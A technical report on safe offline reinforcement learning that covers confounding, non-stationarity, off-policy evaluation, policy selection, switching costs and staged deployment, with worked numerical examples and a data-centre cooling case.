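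Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, their policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of patients. The theorem assumes that Γ is large enough to cover the influence of unrecorded factors on treatment, and that every patient had some minimum chance of receiving each treatment. The right Γ can't be determined from the logs. One way to choose it is to drop a recorded fact, such as age, see how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and ask whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much.

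Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone therapy, a case in which doctors had drawn the wrong conclusion from observational data. An observational study by the Women's Health Initiative had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. In the parallel randomised trial, the incidence rose so much that the hormone arm had to stop early. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to live more healthily. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. They scored each policy by blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment to represent symptom relief.

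With a moderate bonus, the methods that ignored hidden influences did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better for some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the robust method could not improve on treating nobody, and with a large one it treated too few women and did worse than the ordinary methods. The robust method can therefore work on real confounded records, but the size of the gain depends on a bonus that the researchers set.

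The theorem covers a single decision per patient. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) develops more statistically efficient estimates for the same kind of problem. Hidden influences can accumulate over a sequence of decisions. With even odds and Γ = 1.2, the largest permitted weight is 1.2 times the smallest for one decision, but about 6 times the smallest for ten. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the odds bound to long-running problems. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) notes that without a limit of this kind, the bounds are typically vacuous. When the resulting range of values is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting data that resolve the confounding before trusting the evaluation.

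Randomising some decisions removes the problem, because a random choice doesn't depend on unrecorded information. Automatic controllers are also less prone to it than doctors, because engineers know which inputs a controller uses and can log them all. The problem returns if an operator overrides the controller after hearing a strange noise that the log doesn't record.

### Change over time

The theorems assume that records from January and June come from the same environment. If filters clog or customers' tastes shift in between, an average over those records describes an environment that no longer exists. The old policy's return changes too, so a new policy that would have beaten it throughout the logged period may do worse than it next month.

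Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, show how much damage a small change can do. If the transition probabilities shift by at most ε from one run to the next, a policy's return can change by up to

γ·Rmax·ε / (1−γ)²

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a shift of 0.001 in the environment can change a policy's return by up to 9.9, out of a maximum of 100. Chandak and colleagues construct an environment that reaches this bound. Assuming that the environment changes slowly is therefore not enough for a useful guarantee, so they assume instead that each policy's return follows a smooth trend.

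SPIN first estimates how a candidate policy would have performed in each past run, by reweighting the logged rewards. It fits a trend to these estimates, extends it into the future and computes a confidence interval for the forecast. It does the same for the existing policy. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if the lower end of the candidate's interval is above the upper end of the existing policy's interval.

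One experiment compared SPIN with a similar safety test that assumes a fixed environment. It used a simulated recommender system in which users' interests vary with the seasons. Both methods were supposed to limit the chance of installing a worse policy to 5%.

| Speed of change | Failures, fixed-environment test | Failures, SPIN | Gain, fixed-environment test | Gain, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
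| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The ordinary test failed most often when the change was slowest. Fast change makes the returns fluctuate, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test rejects most candidates and keeps the old policy. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow but centred on outdated values. An operator therefore can't assume that gradual ageing protects a plant from this problem.

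SPIN slightly exceeded its 5% target at the two higher speeds. This doesn't contradict its theorem, because the confidence intervals become exact only as the number of runs grows without limit. The method also needs the old policy's action probabilities, and that policy must have tried every action in every state. Sudden breaks, such as a replaced sensor or a damaged robot, and changes that the policy itself causes violate the assumption of a smooth trend.

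### Delays and outside disturbances

A delay breaks the Markov assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. In NeoRL-2's pipeline task, for example, identical readings can lead to different outcomes if the earlier gate settings differed. A learner given only the readings averages these cases, and its value estimates may be wrong for both.

Adding recent actions to the state restores the Markov property but requires much more data. With 4 actions and a delay of four steps, each original state becomes 4⁴ = 256 states, so the 25-state example has 25,600 state-action pairs instead of 100.

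The alternative is to estimate the present state from the last reading and the actions taken since. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network that makes this estimate together with the policy. Training used logs without delays, and the policies then ran with delayed readings. On the medium-quality Hopper logs with a four-step delay, the method scored 79.4, while two standard methods, CQL and IQL, scored 8.2 and 5.3. On HalfCheetah, the new method's score fell from 47.4 with a four-step delay to 6.4 with a sixteen-step delay. The method assumes a known, fixed delay, and the paper leaves tight bounds for limited offline data as an open problem.

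That experiment resembles training in a simulator or on idealised logs. Logs from the plant itself would already contain the delay, and the error would then be leaving recent actions out of the state.

Outside disturbances don't always violate the assumptions. If a gust of wind is independent of earlier gusts, the proofs can treat it as part of the chance in each transition. But a heatwave lasts for days, so today's heat helps to predict tomorrow's. Unless the state includes the outdoor temperature, the environment's rules seem to keep changing. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, point out that the same system can count as partially observed, non-stationary or random, depending on how one describes it. They added delays, noise and other difficulties to simulated robots and found that leading methods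 failed quickly even when each difficulty was mild. Those methods were learning online and could adapt by trial and error, which an offline learner can't do.

A disturbance can also affect the sensors rather than the plant. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) study sensors with an unknown error that stays constant during a run and changes between runs. A policy trained on accurate readings then misjudges its state throughout the run. Their method forecasts the error from those in earlier runs, then refines the estimate during the run, which is possible because a constant error cancels out of the difference between two readings. For example, if a robot in a maze moves three steps north and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its position sensor showed. They report consistent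 improvements over competing methods, but the forecasts require someone to measure past errors eventually, for instance at each recalibration.

### Settings and solvers

Even with perfect logs, someone has to choose how pessimistic the method should be. The settings in the proofs are usually too cautious to be useful, so researchers keep whichever ones work best in trials.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical goal of offline reinforcement learning as getting the policy's performance entirely from the offline data, which rules out such trials. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, measured how much published results depend on breaking this rule. They used NeoRL's data on policies trained with different settings to calculate the expected return of the best policy when an operator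 picks a given number of them at random and tries each one live. The table shows their results for Hopper. A dash means the method had fewer settings than trials.

| Method | 1 trial | 3 trials | 4 trials | 8 trials | 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | – |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | – |
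| MOPO | 11 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 78 |

CQL's return rises by 60% when it gets 30 trials instead of one, with the same logs and algorithm. The clone, which has only three settings, stays ahead until CQL has had more than four trials.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared CQL, TD3BC and cloning on energy storage, stock trading and the industrial process. Each method had the same number of settings, and the logs came from controllers without added noise. Cloning was again competitive when few trials were allowed. Their calculation assumes that policies are chosen at random, so a reliable way to rank them from the logs would reduce the number of trials. It also counts only the best policy found and leaves out the harm done by the others, though in a power plant each of the 29 rejected policies would have run the equipment for a while.

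Imperfect optimisation also weakens the guarantees. Many proofs assume that the true value function lies within the class the learner searches, but even if it does, training may not find it. ATAC's slack, for instance, includes the optimiser's error, and nobody knows how large that error is.

Kallus and Zhou limit this problem by checking the policy their search finds. The search can get stuck, so they restart it 15 times from random points. For any given policy, however, they can compute the worst-case weights exactly by sorting the logged outcomes. They return the baseline if the final policy's worst-case advantage is negative, so a poor search can reduce the improvement but doesn't break the guarantee. ARMOR's neural version can't make the same check, because its adversary is itself a trained network.

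## Can a better policy be recognised before it is deployed?

An operator who can't run dozens of live trials has to judge new policies from the logs. The deployed policy's return can be estimated directly by averaging the returns in its own recent logs. The new policy has never run, so its return has to be estimated from records of decisions it didn't make, which is called off-policy evaluation. The two main families of methods reweight the logged runs or fit a value function for the new policy.

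### Reweighting the logged runs

Importance sampling gives a logged run more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it than the old policy was. Suppose each run of a cooling plant involves one decision, the fan speed. The old policy chose 60% in 10 of 100 runs, with an average return of 75, and 80% in the other 90, with an average return of 62. A new policy would choose each speed half the time. The runs at 60% get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the runs at 80% get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted average return is 68.5, halfway between 75 and 62, which matches the new policy's even split between the two speeds.

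With several decisions per run, the ratios multiply:

weight of a run = product over its steps of π(a|s) / b(a|s)

estimated return = average over the runs of (weight × return)

where π is the new policy and b the behaviour policy. The environment's own transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and nobody needs to know them. The method works without a model of the environment or a value function. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one would take.

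A single estimate can still be very wrong. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 at each step where the logged action matches the new policy's, and 0 where it doesn't. A run that matches at all 20 steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and every other run has a weight of 0. Only about one run in a million matches at every step, so an operator with 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of estimating a return of 0. If one run does match, the estimate is about 105 times that run's return. Even if every matching run had a return of 1, the operator would need about 105 million runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

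Small changes are easier to evaluate, but only over short runs. If the new policy takes the first action 60% of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The standard deviation of the weight is then about 1.1 over 20 steps, but about 280 over a day of five-minute steps.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This introduces some bias but reduces the variance and keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns. If one run has nearly all the weight, though, the estimate is close to that run's return. Neither version helps much if the old controller never varies its actions, because a run gets a weight of 0 if a new deterministic policy would have acted differently at any step.

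### Fitting a value function to the new policy

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the long products. It estimates Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards:

1. Start with any function Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each logged step, take the reward r and the next state s′, and compute the target r + γQ(s′, the new policy's action in s′).
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by ordinary regression.
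4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q stops changing.
5. Average Q over the starting states, using the new policy's action in each.

Because FQE works with single steps, it can combine the beginning of one run with the end of another, and it doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities. Its drawback is bias, because step 2 uses the value of the new policy's action even if the logs contain nothing like it. The regression then has to extrapolate, and the next round uses the result as a target. If every round overestimates by 0.1, the final estimate is 10 too high at a discount factor of 0.99.

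Sometimes the values don't converge. Qin and colleagues found that the values tended to explode, so they clipped them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, report that FQE often diverged in preliminary tests on policies trained with CQL.

FQE also has settings of its own, such as the size of the network and the learning rate. An operator who uses FQE to tune the learning method then has to find some way to tune FQE. In supervised learning, held-out data would settle the matter, but the logs don't contain the true values of Q to compare with. The obvious substitute is to measure on held-out steps how far Q(s,a) is from its target in step 2, and to prefer the Q with the smallest squared difference. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why this can select the wrong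 function:

expected squared difference = squared Bellman error + variance of the target

The variance comes from chance in the environment, but its size depends on Q, so a wrong Q can score better by making the target vary less. For example, suppose the first step gives no reward and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The second step gives a reward of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the run ends. Rewards are not discounted.

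| Value function | Start | A | B | Squared difference, first step | Squared difference, second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The wrong function has half the error of the correct one, and more data wouldn't change that.

### Testing one candidate against a floor

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn importance sampling into a rule for deployment. The user chooses a floor for the return and a failure probability δ, and the method proceeds as follows:

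1. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy, preferably the one with the highest predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
3. Compute the weighted return of each test run, and from these a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Install the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise keep the old policy.

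With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the strictest version of the bound is

mean − √( 2·v·ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

where n is the number of test runs and c is a cap on the weighted returns. The mean and the variance v are those of the capped values. Capping can only lower the mean, so it doesn't invalidate the bound, and it limits the damage from a few enormous weights. The method chooses c using a small part of the test data that it then leaves out of the bound.

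Suppose the capped values have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with c = 2 and δ = 0.05. The bound is about 0.53 with 720 test runs but −0.06 with 40, which is useless because no return can be below 0. Unlike SPIBB's bound, this one doesn't contain the number of states, but it depends heavily on the length of the runs because the weights vary more in longer runs.

Thomas and colleagues also tried two less strict bounds. One uses a t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. The other uses the bootstrap, which resamples the test runs 2,000 times to see how much the average varies. In 100,000 trials on a skewed distribution resembling weighted returns, the strict bound never failed, while the bootstrap failed at about the permitted rate of 5%. The strict bound therefore needs more data than necessary, but the other two can exceed their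 stated error rate.

The main experiments used a small grid, an advertising task built from a large company's data, and Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Thomas and colleagues set the floor to an estimate of the old policy's return and δ to 0.05. On Mountain Car, the strict version never changed the policy with 50 logged runs but found improvements with 900. When the candidate mixed the old policy with a new one, in proportions chosen by cross-validation, 400 runs were enough. Another version repeats the procedure and collects new runs with each accepted policy. Using the bootstrap, it found improvements with as few as 50 runs. Policies below the floor passed in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never on the other two tasks.

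The lower bound is an absolute guarantee of the form J(new) ≥ b for one named policy. In the report's invented cooling plant, the operator could set the floor at the contractual return of 55, whatever the deployed controller earns. If a candidate passes, the operator knows that it meets this floor, not just that it is "no worse" than another policy. But the method doesn't promise to find a candidate that passes. The old policy still matters because it determines which actions the logs contain. If the operator sets the floor to the old policy's estimated return, the guarantee doesn't cover the error in that estimate. The environment must also stay the same, as Thomas and colleagues warn.

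Their search favours candidates that importance sampling can evaluate. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) instead trained policies with ordinary offline methods, which ignore the later test. They also used Mountain Car, and their old policy was half-trained and took random actions 30% of the time. Each round supplied 300 new runs, 20 for training and 280 for a bootstrap lower bound. Two of the three learning methods produced policies better than the old one, but weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement in ten rounds.

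Two other estimators detected the improvement, and with one learning method both did so by the fourth round, after about 1,200 runs. One fits a model of the environment and runs the new policy in it. The other, called doubly robust, uses such a model to reduce the variance of importance sampling. Mountain Car has only two state variables, so a good model is easy to fit. In a plant with 80 sensors, a bootstrap based on a wrong model could give a narrow confidence interval that excludes the new policy's true performance.

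### Why the best estimate is usually too high

Thomas and colleagues test only one candidate because each additional test is another chance to accept a bad policy. If each test has error rate δ, testing two candidates on the same data can raise the chance of accepting a bad one to 2δ. If 20 candidates are all just below the floor and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee but widens the square-root term in the bound by about 35%.

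Picking the policy with the highest estimated return causes a similar problem. Suppose 20 policies all have a true return of 50, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the 20 averages 59.3. If the deployed policy's return is 55, the selected policy looks about 4 points better on average but is actually 5 points worse. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, as the highest estimate averages 55.8 with five and 62.5 with 100. Evaluating the selected policy again on separate logs removes this bias, but not errors that recur in both sets, such as faulty extrapolation.

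Choosing the policy with the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random if the bad policies are also the hardest to evaluate. Suppose ten policies stay close to the logs, with true returns of 60 and estimation errors of about 2. Another ten stray far from the logs, with true returns of 40 and estimation errors of about 25. The highest estimate belongs to a bad policy about 86% of the time, whereas a random pick would be bad 50% of the time.

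### NeoRL's selection test

Qin and colleagues tested FQE on NeoRL's nine Walker2d tasks, whose logs come from cautious controllers. For each task, they saved hundreds of policies from all the offline methods at various settings and stages of training. They discarded those from the first half of training, ranked the rest by FQE and compared the ranking with the true returns. They also scored each policy on a scale from 0 (the worst candidate) to 1 (the best).

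The average rank correlation was −0.005, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what random ranking would give. It ranged from −0.28 to 0.34 across the nine tasks and was negative on five. The top-ranked policy scored 0.09 on average, against 0.43 for a random pick, and was below the random average on every task. Running the top five live and keeping the best would have raised the score only to 0.33. Choosing a policy by FQE was therefore worse than choosing at random, at least with the default settings used here.

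In the published version, Qin and colleagues extended the test to all 52 tasks, used separate logs for evaluation, and added weighted importance sampling. The table shows average ranks among the same ten policies, where lower is better.

| How the policies were selected | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Deterministic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true return in the simulator | 2.19 | 5.04 | 4.88 |
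| By FQE | 4.35 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| By weighted importance sampling | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.69 |

CQL's clear lead over the controller disappears once the operator has to choose CQL's settings from logs. No offline method had a better average rank than the controller under either estimator. The estimators gave high scores to some very poor policies and similar scores to some policies with very different returns. Qin and colleagues suggest that narrow logs make the true return hard to estimate, and that methods designed only to rank policies might do better.

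### Whether selection has improved

Selection has improved since then when the logs cover a wide range of behaviour, but narrow logs remain a serious problem. Liu and colleagues and van der Laan and colleagues work on choosing between value functions, the step that would allow an operator to tune FQE. Both avoid squaring the difference between Q and its target. The newer method, pairwise Bellman validation, computes for each pair of candidates the average over held-out steps of

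(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) × (Qᵢ(s,a) − target)

Randomness in the environment now averages out instead of adding to the score. In the example with states A and B, the correct function scores 0 against the wrong one, and the wrong function scores about 0.03 against the correct one. The method selects the candidate whose worst score is lowest, after subtracting a penalty that limits the influence of poor candidates on the comparison. It can only choose from the candidates it receives, so at least one has to be good.

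van der Laan and colleagues compared it with LSTD-Tournament, the method of Liu and colleagues, and with the squared difference. The Hopper columns give the average error in the estimated return, in units of return. The last column covers 220 cases from DeepOPE, a benchmark for off-policy evaluation, and gives the error as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
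|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
| Squared difference | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

Both new methods clearly beat the squared difference, but poor coverage roughly triples their error on Hopper. On DeepOPE, an error of 0.6 is too large to be useful, because anyone who knew the returns of the best and worst policies could always guess the midpoint and never be wrong by more than 0.5. An error shared by all the policies would leave their ranking unchanged, but it would still mislead an operator comparing the top-ranked policy's estimated return with a known return.

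*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) presents SOReL, a method that fits several models of the environment to the logs, runs the policy in all of them, and uses the median return as its estimate. The average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. If the models disagree widely, the operator has reason not to trust the estimate. But the researchers collected these logs to cover a broad range of states and actions, and the HalfCheetah figure leaves out the dataset sizes at which a calibration check failed. They acknowledge that estimates from logs with limited coverage are inherently biased.

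When SOReL chose its own settings this way, the correlation between predicted and true returns was 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.70 on Hopper. A companion method, TOReL, uses the same kind of prediction to choose settings for other offline methods, so the prediction only has to rise and fall with the true return, not match it. Fellows and colleagues report that TOReL did at least as well as selection with standard estimators such as FQE, and about as well as a tuning method that tests policies live.

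A simpler signal is the value a policy's own critic assigns to it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, using records of buses running without such control. It ranks the policies by their average critic value at the end of training. The proposed workflow uses this ranking only to shortlist several policies, then runs them in the real system and keeps the one that performs best.

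Other recent work also uses offline estimates mainly to shortlist policies. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ranks policies with FQE on held-out logs and evaluates only the top few online. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (2026) describes deploying a policy based on such estimates alone as risky, and uses limited live interaction to choose between candidates and improve them.

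## When is a relatively better policy good enough to replace the running one?

An operator who has found a promising policy still has to decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. The new policy has to earn back the cost of the change while it runs:

T × g > K + p × L

Replacing the deployed policy is worthwhile if the yearly gain g is at least (K + pL)/T, where K is the cost of switching and validation, p is the chance of a serious failure, L is the cost of that failure, and T is the number of years the new policy will run. This is an expected-cost calculation, so it suits a company that could absorb the loss L. A hospital, or a company that L would bankrupt, needs a separate limit on p.

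In the invented cooling plant, the deployed controller has a return of 70. Suppose each extra point saves $1,000 a year and a new policy would run for four years. Switching and validation cost $15,000, and there is a 2% chance of a failure that costs $250,000. The expected cost of replacing the controller is then $20,000, so the new policy has to gain at least 5 points. A policy with a return of 73 is better than the deployed one, but installing it would leave the company $8,000 worse off on average.

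A guarantee of "no worse" establishes only that g is at least 0. If g is 0, the left-hand side is 0 however long the policy runs, so any cost makes the switch a loss. The guarantee limits the damage, but justifying the switch requires something more, such as an estimate of the actual gain. Replacing the current policy with one that isn't better is usually feasible but a waste of money, though he calls it infeasible.

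An operator can also include the required gain in the guarantee. The user chooses the floor in the test by Thomas and colleagues, so the operator of this plant could set it at 75 instead of 70. Fewer candidates would pass, but passing would be enough reason to install one.

Equal performance can be enough if the new policy has some other advantage, for instance if the manufacturer no longer supports the old controller. Medicine has long used this argument in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a small margin. Doctors may accept that margin in return for fewer side effects or a lower price. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found many in which the compensating benefit was unclear or purely theoretical. For example, the designers of a stent that dissolves in the artery expected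 patients to need anti-clotting drugs for a shorter time and to have fewer late clots, but in comparisons with conventional stents such benefits could be absent or reversed. An operator who justifies a switch by lower maintenance costs should therefore measure those costs too.

The comparison also needs a sensible baseline. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that a "no worse" result means little unless good evidence supports the standard treatment. If the running controller had a return of 40 and the contract required 55, a new policy with a return of 50 would easily pass the 5-point test but still breach the contract. It might be a reasonable stopgap, but the operator needs a second test to check whether a policy meets the contract.

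### How small losses add up

Most plants will replace their policy more than once. If each new policy becomes the baseline for the next, the permitted losses accumulate. With a slack of ζ and a failure probability of δ in each round, k rounds give

J(policy k) ≥ J(original) − kζ, with probability at least 1 − kδ

In this example, the slack is 2% of the value range, the failure probability is 5%, and the original controller has a return of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

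| Replacements | Lowest permitted return, rolling baseline | Lowest permitted return, fixed baseline | Chance of at least one broken guarantee, upper bound | The same chance if rounds are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 68 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 60 | 68 | 25% | 23% |
| 8 | 54 | 68 | 40% | 34% |
| 10 | 50 | 68 | 50% | 40% |

After ten rounds, the plant may have lost 20% of the value range even if every guarantee held. It may fall below the contractual 55 by the eighth round. If a guarantee fails, the loss can be larger.

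The upper bound is the sum of the failure probabilities. The original paper by Thomas and colleagues misprinted it as 2δ for any number of rounds, and Thomas (2017) corrected it to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. He adds that nobody has shown whether the lower figure for independent rounds holds for the paper's method, because its rounds share training data.

Medical researchers call the same process biocreep, in which a slightly inferior drug becomes the standard for testing the next one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, looked for it in trials registered between 2000 and 2007. They obtained results for 63 of 74 completed trials, and on average the new treatment did better than the standard, so there was no general decline. They still warn that some truly worse treatments could win approval. The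 same may be true of learned policies. Because training optimizes for higher return, the typical replacement could well be an improvement, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it.

Some methods use a rolling baseline by design. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a candidate replaces the current policy when the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance, and it then becomes the baseline for the next candidate. The rule doesn't deliberately accept worse policies, but if the estimate for the current policy is 2 points too low, a candidate almost 2 points worse can replace it.

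An operator can prevent this by keeping the original policy as a fixed reference. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) lets the user set the floor in each round at the performance of either the original policy or the previous one. If the floor is set by the original policy, the permitted loss stays at 2 points after any number of rounds. The failure probabilities still add up, so an operator planning ten rounds should allow 0.5% in each to keep the total at 5%. Allowing 0.5% instead of 5% widens the square-root term in the strict bound of Thomas and colleagues by about 27%.

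A fixed reference has two drawbacks. First, if the plant has improved from 70 to 85, a comparison with the original policy alone would allow it to fall back to 68. The operator should therefore compare each candidate with the deployed policy to see whether switching is worthwhile, and with the original to limit the total loss. Second, a retired controller produces no new data, and its return may have changed as the equipment aged. Running it on a few units, or for a few days each month, keeps the comparison current. In migraine research, *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing the permitted loss partly on the original drug's trials against placebo, and not only on the latest comparison between two drugs.

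Replacing the policy repeatedly also affects the data collected. Importance sampling is most precise for candidates that resemble the policy that produced the logs, so if only one policy runs in each round, near-copies of it have the best chance of passing the next test. Cohen and colleagues instead deploy several different policies that passed, which gives dissimilar candidates a fairer chance.

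### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new policy receives live sensor readings and computes its actions, but the old controller keeps running the plant. This exposes, without risk, missing inputs, commands outside the permitted range and slow computation. It can't measure the new policy's return. If the new policy keeps proposing slower fans, the room stays cool because the old controller never slows them, so the proposal looks harmless.

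The next step is to give the new policy control of a small part of the system. For a website, *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) mentions 1%, 10% and 50% of users as possible sizes. If a new policy is 10% worse and serves 1% of users, the overall loss is 0.1%. A small first stage is good for catching disasters, but it takes a very long time to detect small differences.

A stage can also give misleading results when parts of the system affect each other. A cooling unit running the new policy shares the room with units running the old one, which may compensate for its mistakes or work against it, so a result from four units may not hold for eleven.

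### How large a live trial has to be

A randomised comparison is the most reliable way to measure the gain. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, describes the simplest kind, an A/B test, which splits traffic at random between the existing system and the new version and compares the outcomes. Random assignment removes the confounding that can distort ordinary logs.

The number of observations depends on how small a gain the operator wants to detect. The usual error rates are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one. With σ for the standard deviation of the outcome and Δ for the gain, each group then needs

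n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16 σ²/Δ²

The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) expresses such a formula in relative terms. Each group needs n ≈ 16c²/f² observations, where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean and f is the gain as a fraction of the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, c is 1, and detecting a 1% gain takes 16/0.0001 = 160,000 observations per group, or 320,000 in all. Detecting a 10% gain takes 1,600 per group.

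These figures assume groups of equal size. With only 1% of users on the new policy, detecting a 1% gain would take about 8.1 million users instead of 320,000. Detecting a 10% loss would take about 81,000 users, about 800 of them on the new policy.

Showing that a switch is worthwhile takes more data than showing that the new policy is better. Suppose the true gain is 3% and the break-even gain is 2%. About 18,000 observations per group are enough to distinguish 3% from zero, but distinguishing it from 2% takes about 160,000. An operator with a modest gain and a substantial switching cost may never have enough data to tell whether switching is worthwhile.

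A plant has no users to split between controllers, so its operators can instead toss a coin each morning to decide which controller runs that day. They can ignore data from the first few hours, while the effects of the previous day fade. Energy use in a plant often varies much less than customers' spending. If it varies by 5% from day to day and the days are independent, detecting a 1% gain takes about 400 days per controller, but a 14% gain should be obvious within a week or two.

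Operators can spoil the comparison by overriding the assigned controller. If they keep correcting the new policy by hand, the two groups become more alike, which makes a bad policy more likely to pass a "no worse" test. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that in medical trials, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. A trial of a new policy should therefore log every override.

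### Data-centre cooling

Zhan and colleagues followed several of these steps in the two server rooms. They chose policies using offline estimates and open-loop inspection, which means checking the proposed actions without carrying them out. The chosen policy then took over the cooling units in stages. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Period in 2024 | Controller | Room A | Room B |
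|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 May | PID | 4.42, 4.32 | 6.03, 6.04 |
| 7 to 9 May | Learned policy, 4 units | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
| 23 to 29 September | Learned policy, 6 units | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Late October to mid-November | Learned policy, all units | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The PID figures hardly differ between the two days, so ordinary daily variation probably doesn't explain the drop on 7 May. The larger savings in autumn are less certain, because the percentages still use the May figures as the baseline. It helps that when the learned policy took over in late October and November, the cooling water's temperature and the pump frequency stayed steady while the cooling units' share of energy fell. In short runs with different numbers of units, savings were also larger when the policy controlled more of them. Choosing between PID and the learned policy at random each day would have given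 clearer evidence.

When the policy controlled all units, it saved roughly 12 kilowatts across the two rooms, or about 108,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is worth about $11,000 a year, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A project costing $100,000 would take nine years to pay for itself in these two rooms alone, but less than a year if the same software worked in 20 similar rooms at little extra cost.

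Zhan and colleagues used no theorem about improvement. Their learning rule resembles TD3BC, with a good deal of physics added. They built the network around a map of which cooling units affect which sensors, and they required the learned dynamics to be consistent when run backwards in time, as the basic laws of physics are. Removing this requirement made the policy much less efficient on a small test installation. The reward penalised high temperatures, and the system averaged each command with the previous four to prevent abrupt changes.

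Some methods failed on the same installation, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a limit of 22°C in the cold aisle. CQL and an older cooling method, CCA, used little energy but did badly at keeping the temperature below the limit. CQL had the best record of the offline methods in NeoRL, so a good benchmark ranking did not prevent failure on this hardware.

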